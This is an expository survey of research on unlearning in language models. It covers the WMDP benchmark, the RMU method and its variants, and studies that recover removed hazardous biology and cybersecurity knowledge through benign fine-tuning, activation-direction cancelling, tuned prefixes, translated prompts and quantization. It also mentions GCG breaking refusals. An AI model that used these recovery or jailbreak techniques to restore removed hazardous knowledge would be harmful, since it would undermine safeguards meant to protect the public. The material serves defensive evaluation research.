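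### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, one document that repeated a long passage of mock Latin was enough to create several such tokens. When a prompt contains one of these tokens, a model may be unable to repeat it, may make up something else in its place, or may start repeating itself.

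Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, devised a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. They set aside tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text, then ranked the rest by how much their embeddings resembled those of untrained tokens. In most models, a token that never appears in the training text gets no useful updates to its input embedding, so weight decay gradually shrinks it. An embedding close to zero therefore suggests that the token was rarely or never trained.

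Some models use the same table to read tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so every training step changes every embedding. For these models, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*, and measured how far the embedding *E* of each token *i* points away from it:

distance(*i*) = 1 − (*E*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*E*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A small distance suggests that the token received little training. Finally, they took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and gave the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to repeat any normal token. If a token's probability stayed below 1% in every prompt, they counted it as confirmed. To check whether testing only 2% was enough, they ran the prompts on nearly all the tokens of OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public. This confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the original 2%. The ranking also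 closely followed how often each token occurred in the training text.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, though some models fell outside that range. The percentages in the table are calculated from Land and Bartolo's counts.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
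| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

A token that never occurred in training meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of absence, because its embedding would look the same if its ID had been assigned to a different string. Absence is a matter of degree for tokens that occurred a handful of times.

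The first four rows of the table suggest that ordinary training fills the gap. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from that model's training text. GPT-NeoX has 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo has 178. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use GPT-2's tokenizer. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than training one model on its missing tokens would be. But developers rely on the same principle when they reserve unused tokens in a vocabulary so they can give them a meaning later through fine-tuning.

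### What it takes to close each gap

Users can work around a model's trouble with letters without changing its weights, by spacing out the word or asking for code. These workarounds rarely help with a token the model has not learned, unless the new spacing makes the tokenizer split the string differently. Otherwise, the model needs training text that contains the token. The Olmo 3 comparison suggests that a small amount of training text also helps with letters. That text can use different words from the ones the model is later asked about, because the model already stores much of the spelling and mainly lacks training in using it.

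Developers have good reason to close both gaps. Miscounted letters embarrass them, and Land and Bartolo warn that rarely trained tokens waste space in the vocabulary and may help users get past a model's safeguards. The survival of either gap doesn't show that it would be hard to close. When developers remove a capability deliberately, they want the gap to last, but an outsider with the weights may want to close it.

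## Unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is one of the most widely used methods for removing a subject from a trained language model, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU lowers a model's score on that test almost to the level of guessing. Later that year, two other groups restored nearly all of the score without teaching the model the missing subject.

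### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and it cost over $200,000 to develop. For each subject, they worked out the stages of an attack, such as scouting a computer network, breaking in and keeping control of it. They then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

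A public list of questions about building weapons could help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. They also favoured questions about offensive knowledge, because forgetting laboratory safety rules would make a model less useful to honest users without making it safer.

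To test whether these questions work as a proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is good evidence that the public biology questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts. The check did not cover the other two subjects.

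A model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to help someone build a weapon, because it may not be able to combine the facts into a workable plan. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge. That inference is reasonable for an untreated model but much weaker after unlearning, which may only have hidden the knowledge.

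### How RMU changes a model

RMU fine-tunes a model on two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. The biology forget set consists of research papers that the question writers had used, and the cybersecurity one consists of passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model never trains on the WMDP questions. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered general biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

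Before training starts, the program draws a random vector *u* of length 1 and keeps it fixed. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. It then takes each token *t* of a forget text and measures how far the activation at a chosen layer is from a scaled copy of *u*:

L_forget = average over *t* of ‖M_updated(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

Here M_updated(*t*) is the activation in the model under training, and the number *c* sets the length of the target vector. For the retain text, the program measures how far each activation has moved from its value M_frozen(*t*) in the original model:

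L_retain = average over *t* of ‖M_updated(*t*) − M_frozen(*t*)‖²

Training adjusts the weights to make a weighted sum of the two as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

An invented example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with the activation (2, 5) adds (2 − 6)² + (5 − 8)² = 25 to the loss. A retain token that has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) adds 0.1² × α. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, so this comes to 12. Training can therefore move the activations on hazardous text a long way but must leave the others almost unchanged.

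The program computes this loss at a single layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it, leaving later layers unchanged. Within those three layers, it changes only the part that researchers believe holds most factual knowledge. The program computed the loss at the 7th layer in Zephyr and, in two larger open models, at the 7th in Mixtral and the 15th in Yi-34B. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, it alternates between the two subjects.

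The direction of the target vector seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that it worked because it made the activations larger. Li and colleagues therefore switched to a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* later replaced the random vector with one associated with truthful answers. RMU still removed the hazardous knowledge, and the model's scores on a truthfulness benchmark also rose. Li and colleagues suggest that the later layers can't process abnormally large activations. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to their original size.

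### The original results

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU, in percent. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

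On biology, Zephyr kept about 16% of its original margin over guessing:

(31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25) = 6.2 / 38.7 ≈ 16%

The three older methods in the comparison all performed much worse than RMU. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left Zephyr with a biology score of 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

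Zephyr's overall MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, but its accuracy fell more in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. On the virology questions it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and on computer security it fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology lost only about five points. Because the retain set is Wikipedia articles, nothing in the training distinguishes introductory virology from hazardous virology.

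Li and colleagues designed RMU for models whose weights stay private. A developer that lets customers fine-tune such a model can apply RMU after the fine-tuning and before deployment. The researchers tested this setting with GCG, a program that searches for a string of odd tokens that makes a model comply with a request. On one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, GCG overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. With RMU applied, the model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

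"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced RMU, does not claim that the method would stop someone who has the weights. Fine-tuning an RMU version of Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set restored its WMDP score. The paper also concedes that a method that changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", but elsewhere it treats the failure of linear probes as a sign that RMU does more than hide information.

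### Recovery without teaching the subject

Fine-tuning on texts about hacking may teach a model to hack, so the Mistral result does not show whether the knowledge had survived. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition, counting a recovery only if it left the weights unchanged or used training text that revealed little or nothing about the tested knowledge. They used Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr.

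For comparison, they also trained Zephyr with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes chosen answers less probable. They separately used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training, to make the model refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the untreated model scored 64.4%.

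| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Specially tuned text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

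The last test restored the RMU model to its original score without retraining. Łucki and colleagues compared the average activations of the treated and untreated models at each layer, then removed the direction in which they differed while the treated model answered. The correction is unlikely to have transferred knowledge from the untreated model, even though they used that model to find the directions. It consisted of one direction per layer, the same for every question, which could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions.

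Five texts from the forget set are also far too few to teach the biology covered by 1,273 questions, though they are about the right subject. The retain set provides a cleaner test because it excludes the hazardous topics. Training on ten retain-set examples raised the RMU model's score to 61.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. After training on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models had recovered fully.

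The tuned text deserves more suspicion, because Feng and colleagues showed that a prompt can itself supply answers. But Łucki and colleagues tuned theirs on only six questions, and the 24-point gain amounts to about 300 more correct answers. The tuned text's success also shows why the original GCG test was misleading. RMU adds a lot of noise inside the model when it encounters hazardous content, and this disrupts GCG's search. An attack that accounted for the noise succeeded.

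In all four attempts at recovery, the RMU model regained a higher score than the model with ordinary refusal training, even though RMU was intended to provide a firmer safeguard than refusals. NPO held up better than either, but it reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU reduced it to 57.1%.

These results come from one fairly small model, Zephyr, and its cybersecurity scores were more erratic because it had less knowledge to lose. Restoring the model's score also did not necessarily make it useful again. The texts that produced the highest scores did not always restore fluent conversation. With some of the tuned texts, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

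### Reworded questions and ordinary web text

Most of those tests require the weights. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested what a person could do with prompts alone. They applied RMU and an older method, LLMU, to Zephyr and Llama 3 8B. They tried to remove the WMDP subjects in one set of experiments and all of biology, using text from Wikipedia, in another. They then translated the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday words, rewrote questions as poems, or added five solved questions from another subject before the test question.

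Doshi and Stickland report that such changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest gains were for LLMU, whose scores started near zero. For example, translation into Farsi raised its Llama score on cybersecurity from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. Scores can fall that low because Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong, whereas Li and colleagues always took the most probable of the four answer letters.

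On the WMDP questions, the best prompt for an RMU model was a translation into Hindi, which doubled Zephyr's biology accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. However, among the questions that the model actually answered, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the share of questions it answered:

14.6 / 39.1 ≈ 37% before translation

29.3 / 32.1 ≈ 91% after translation

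The translation therefore made the model answer more often, with no sign that it knew more. The experiment that removed all of biology provides somewhat better evidence of hidden knowledge. Adding five solved jurisprudence questions to the prompt raised the RMU version of Llama's score from 13.6% to 37.6%, and its accuracy on answered questions from 34.2% to 42.4%. That was the best result from many prompts, but still far below the original 69.6%.

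Retraining gave a much clearer result. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, for 1,000 steps.

| RMU model and subject | Before RMU | After RMU | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Zephyr, cybersecurity | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

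Some of those web pages may have mentioned biology or hacking, but chance mentions could not have returned every model to within about a point of its original score. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough. Applying RMU took around 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and undoing it took about as long. Because the training text was harmless, a customer could also restore the knowledge by accident. A developer who offers fine-tuning would therefore have to apply RMU again after every customer's training run, as Li and colleagues proposed.

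### Why probes miss the knowledge

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to read off the answer it would give there. The logit lens could read correct answers at layer 19 of the original Zephyr, but its accuracy on the RMU version was only 31.8% even at the best layer. Yet the RMU model scored 64.7% once the researchers cancelled the directions that RMU had introduced, so its weights still held knowledge that the logit lens had not revealed.

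The explanation is that RMU acts at layer 7 of Zephyr, well before the answer becomes readable. The network works out an answer over many layers, using facts stored in its weights, and a probe can find the answer in the activations only after that. RMU pushes the activations for every hazardous question toward the same large vector, *c* · *u*. *Forget What Comes Next* describes the extreme case, in which all of these activations reach that vector. The later layers would then receive the same input for every hazardous question, so they would have to respond to each in the same way.

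A probe at layer 7 is thus too early to find an answer, and by layer 20 the computation has already gone wrong. The weights after layer 7 have not changed, so any facts they stored are still there, and the model can answer when the later layers receive usable activations again. The push toward *c* · *u* was probably also incomplete. If RMU had erased all the differences between questions, cancelling a few directions should not have restored the score so fully. More likely, the differences survived but were masked by a large signal common to all the questions.

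A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that an RMU model has lost the facts, because RMU would make the probe fail whether or not the weights still held them. Such tests would also have ranked the three methods in the wrong order, since RMU looked the sturdiest under the logit lens but was the easiest to reverse.

### RMU and its variants since 2025

Later work has tried to make RMU more precise and harder to undo. One variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the scale *c* according to the size of the activations on the forget text, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed another variant, SRMU, in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. SRMU weights each number in the activation according to how active it is on forget text compared with retain text, so training mostly alters the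 numbers tied to the hazardous subject.

RMU, Adaptive RMU and SRMU performed similarly on Zephyr when WikiText was the retain set. Average WMDP accuracy ended between 26.0% and 28.4%, and MMLU between 55.0% and 57.1%. Chen and colleagues then used retain text from the same subject as the forget text, as a developer would want to do to protect ordinary biology. With this retain set, RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous biology only from 64.7% to 48.5%. Adaptive RMU reduced it to 49.3% and SRMU to 38.3%, and all three models lost at least six points on MMLU. The near-chance scores in the original paper therefore depended partly on a retain set that had little in common with the hazardous text. Chen and colleagues did not try to recover the knowledge, so SRMU's lower score may only mean that it hides more of it.

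Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why retraining reverses these methods so quickly. They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into components and ranked these by how much they vary from token to token. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes those, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the share of the change in component *k* that an attacker reverses after *T* training steps:

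recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*a* × σₖ² × *T*)

Here σₖ² is the component's variance and *a* is a constant. If *a* × σₖ² equals 1, three steps reverse about 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, the same three steps reverse about 3%. On this account, RMU makes its changes where an attacker can undo them in the fewest steps.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the RMU loss. They tested the result by retraining the model on some facts from the forget set and asking about others, a design they took from Deeb and Roger. Standard RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining raised it back to 54.6%. Standard RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, a much larger drop than the one point it caused in Zephyr in 2024.

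The new loss made almost no difference by itself, since accuracy still returned to 53.9%. It helped when they combined it with an existing technique that filters the dominant components out of each weight update. The model then kept an MMLU score of 64.7% and rose from 31.7% to 43.3% after retraining. Even this version ended with more than half of the original margin over guessing:

(43.3 − 25) / (57.6 − 25) = 18.3 / 32.6 ≈ 56%

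## Testing whether unlearned facts remain in the weights

Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's score by training it on a handful of harmless texts. They concluded that the knowledge had survived, but this depends on a judgement about what those texts could have taught the model. Deeb and Roger designed a test that depends less on such judgements, because they retrained the model on facts that are useless for guessing the facts being tested.

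### When a fact counts as removed

Deeb and Roger illustrate their strict definition of absence with the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. They imagine training many models on texts that all give 1948 and many more on texts that all give 1949, then making every model unlearn the year. If someone who inspects the weights can tell which year a model was taught, the weights still hold the fact.

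Information theory expresses this as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after ordinary training and *U* the unlearning method. Full removal then means:

I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

If the two years are equally likely beforehand and the right one can always be recovered from the weights, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the best guess from the weights is always 75% reliable, it is about 0.19 bits, and if the best guess is no better than a coin toss, it is zero. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer by inference, such as whether the founding year was 1948 or 1949. A choice between 1948 and a million years ago wouldn't qualify, because common sense rules out the earlier date.

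Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, because that would require pretraining it again on different data. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it with an attack.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The test starts with facts that the model knows and that are almost unrelated to each other. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help someone guess that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. The tester splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and applies the unlearning method to both. The tester then retrains the model on T alone and asks it about V.

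If the unlearning erased the facts, retraining on T should not help the model answer V, since neither the weights nor T contain those answers. If the unlearning only taught the model to withhold such answers, retraining on T may undo that habit for V as well. Because T doesn't contain the answers to V, the tester can also retrain for much longer than in earlier tests without teaching the model those answers.

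Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

Both models get the same practice with the question format, so it should not inflate the recovery rate. But the formula does not subtract the 25% score expected from guessing on four-option questions. If the original model scores 70%, a model with no knowledge of V would have a recovery rate of 25 / 70 ≈ 36% rather than zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which keeps roughly 81% of the original model's margin over guessing.

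Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from pretraining. The first, Years, covers major events of the 20th century. The second uses MMLU questions, grouped into ten broad categories that share little information. The third comes from WMDP, which they filtered aggressively because it contains near-duplicates and questions that test a common skill. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. In every dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

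They compared RMU with two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the forget text less probable and the retain text more probable:

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

The other method, random incorrect answers, trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question. All three methods used plain sentences for unlearning, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. If the formats were the same, a model could pass by forgetting the facts only in that format. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for the retraining and reported the best result, averaged over two choices of V.

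RMU and gradient difference considerably lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and random incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three datasets. These figures are for models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, accuracy on Years remained high after retraining.

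Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 and got similar results for RMU. Accuracy on Years fell from 68.4% to 33.0% after unlearning and returned to 64.3% after retraining on T.

### Facts planted by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also used a dataset of invented people with random birth years, so that knowing some of the birth years wouldn't help in guessing the others. These birth years weren't in any model's pretraining data, so they first fine-tuned Llama 3 on them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers.

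That is low, judging by a control model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger trained this Llama 3 model on T, and its accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birthdays, the control's recovery rate would be about 31%, so the two methods may have removed most of the planted facts.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. But they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and the results were sensitive to its details. An early version accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and retraining on T recovered the information after unlearning. When a reviewer's question led them to fix the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answers.

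### What a low recovery rate would prove

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the weights still held the facts, but a low rate is weaker evidence that they did not. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on T would uncover the facts in T and leave those in V hidden.

To see how well the test handles selective hiding, they built a model whose weights certainly held the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half to suppress some birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays, compared with 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

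The test can therefore uncover planted facts even when a model hides some birthdays and not others. This makes it more likely that ordinary gradient difference, which could change every layer, erased the birthdays in the earlier experiment rather than hiding them. The result does not rule out more intricate forms of hiding.

A model may also score poorly after retraining because unlearning has damaged it, as with the collapsed models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. The test does not work for skills, because practicing one part of a skill usually improves the rest.

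### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to use as T. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues therefore tested retraining on text that anyone could get. They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test questions. For example, the retraining text might explain what influenza A is, while the test question asked how to make it more virulent.

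The models answered 70 questions without multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget text less probable, lowered the average to 1.67, and retraining on the harmless paragraphs raised it to 5.2. After NPO, the average was 1, and the same retraining raised it to 5.08. The grades measured how relevant and useful an answer looked, so a fluent but wrong answer could score well. The higher grades after retraining show that the models were discussing the subject again, but not how much of what they wrote was correct.

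Hu and colleagues could easily restore the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, but could not effectively restore its ability to complete sentences. They found the attack much more effective when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

A smaller experiment suggests how harmless text can restore unlearned information that it does not contain. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to memorise long lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair, then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", and the model began to produce the pair again. After 17 steps of retraining, it did so in 100% of tests if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% if it had appeared three times and 0% if it had appeared once.

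Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning had made "Anthony" and "Mark" less probable without breaking the association between them. When retraining made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likely too. An unlearning method can therefore lower the probability of every word in a text but leave the links between the words in place.

### Sentence form and topic

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the apparent advantage of retraining on text related to the forgotten material disappeared when every collection of text got the same number of training steps and was judged by its best score. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter himself. Hu and colleagues had thought that related text works best, and a later benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this. But BLUR trained on each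 collection for one full pass, so larger collections led to more weight updates, and it measured recovery only at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier.

They proposed that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. To test this, they used a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They unlearned everything about ten authors and then tried to recover the authors' names. A typical target question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date.

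They retrained copies of the model on two kinds of text. One kind asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the target questions. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

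Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

Under all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions with a similar form restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few steps of retraining on the questions with a similar form restored some names, while even long retraining on the questions about the same authors restored none. This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights, because the questions that restored them were about other people.

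The comparison tests the effect of topic less cleanly, because the order of the facts also differed. The questions about the same authors often contained the names that the model had to recover, but with the name before the birthplace. For the target question, the model had to produce the name from the birthplace, so the reversal curse may explain part of the poor result.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at which words unlearning had suppressed. The answers in TOFU share a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is…", followed by the name. As unlearning continued, the stock phrase became improbable faster than the names. Retraining on similar questions made the phrase probable again, and the names came back with it, much as "Mark" had followed "Anthony". Hu and colleagues' data also fit this explanation. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in only 9% of tests, no more than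 gibberish did, while English text with the same ending restored it in every test.

The remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that the model can't satisfy the training objective by suppressing one stock phrase. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in varied ways, which reduced their similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, the same retraining restored no names. The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, so it lost less of its other knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions.

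This improvement is easy to make, but the evidence for it comes largely from facts planted by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that testing on such facts can make a method look better than it is. The retraining questions also kept their original form, so the main test does not show how well the improvement would work if an attacker also retrained the model on varied questions.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

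Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge inside the network. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning a single number in the activations, pushes the model toward a given answer *y* to a question *x*:

influence = *h* × ∂P(*y* | *x*) / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the neuron's value, and the second factor is how fast the probability of the answer changes as *h* increases. A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one works against it. If one neuron has an influence of +0.1 on a correct answer, unlearning could erase that support by reducing the influence to zero. It could also leave that neuron unchanged and give another an influence of −0.1, which would cancel the first neuron's effect without removing the stored knowledge.

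Yang and colleagues examined unlearning of facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B. Across the methods they tested, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that later training disrupts them, which lets the original neurons determine the answer again. The influence score only estimates the effect of tiny changes in a neuron, not the effect of removing it, but the finding fits another result in the study. When they read answers from the inner layers of a model after unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer beat a random wrong one only about 20% of the time in some layers. A model with no knowledge would score 50%, so avoiding the right answer that consistently requires some information about what it is.

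They then retrained the unlearned models either on 30% of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining text.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, some forgotten facts | Llama 3.2, unrelated text | Qwen 2.5, some forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 73.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
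| Gradient difference | 54.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.8 | 18.6 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 75.5 | 14.3 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.3 | 13.3 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

Yang and colleagues used three-option questions and tested only those the unlearned model had got wrong, so every model started at 0%. A model that guessed again would score about 33%. Most of the scores after training on unrelated text are no higher than that, so they don't show that any knowledge returned. The results after training on some of the forgotten facts are much stronger, except for NPO on Llama.

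SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever a negative influence changes, so training has to lower the positive influences instead. It resisted retraining best in this comparison, and the model kept most of its other knowledge. On TOFU, its advantage over gradient difference was smaller, and it had none when the retraining text was unrelated.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

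Retraining always adds some information to a model, however carefully the tester chooses the text. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that large models can run on cheaper hardware, adds none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can reverse unlearning. They tested methods that combine gradient ascent or NPO with a term that protects other knowledge. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

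Quantization rounds every weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ, which depends on the largest weight and the number of bits *N*:

Q(*w*) = Δ × round(*w* / Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 200 / 8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to zero and the change disappears. With 8 bits, weights are rounded to multiples of about 1.56, so the change survives as a move from 3.1 to 4.7.

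Developers keep the changes small because large ones damage the model's other abilities. Unlearning studies typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of buckets, the ranges of weights that round to one value. A small change affects the rounded value only if it moves the weight across the edge of its bucket. A weight at a random place in a bucket 25 wide has a 2 / 25 = 8% chance of crossing the edge when it moves by 2.

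Zhang and colleagues included a control model that was never exposed to the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the novels, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels in fine-tuning | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs on retain text held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
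| NPO, outputs on retain text held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, further training on retain text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

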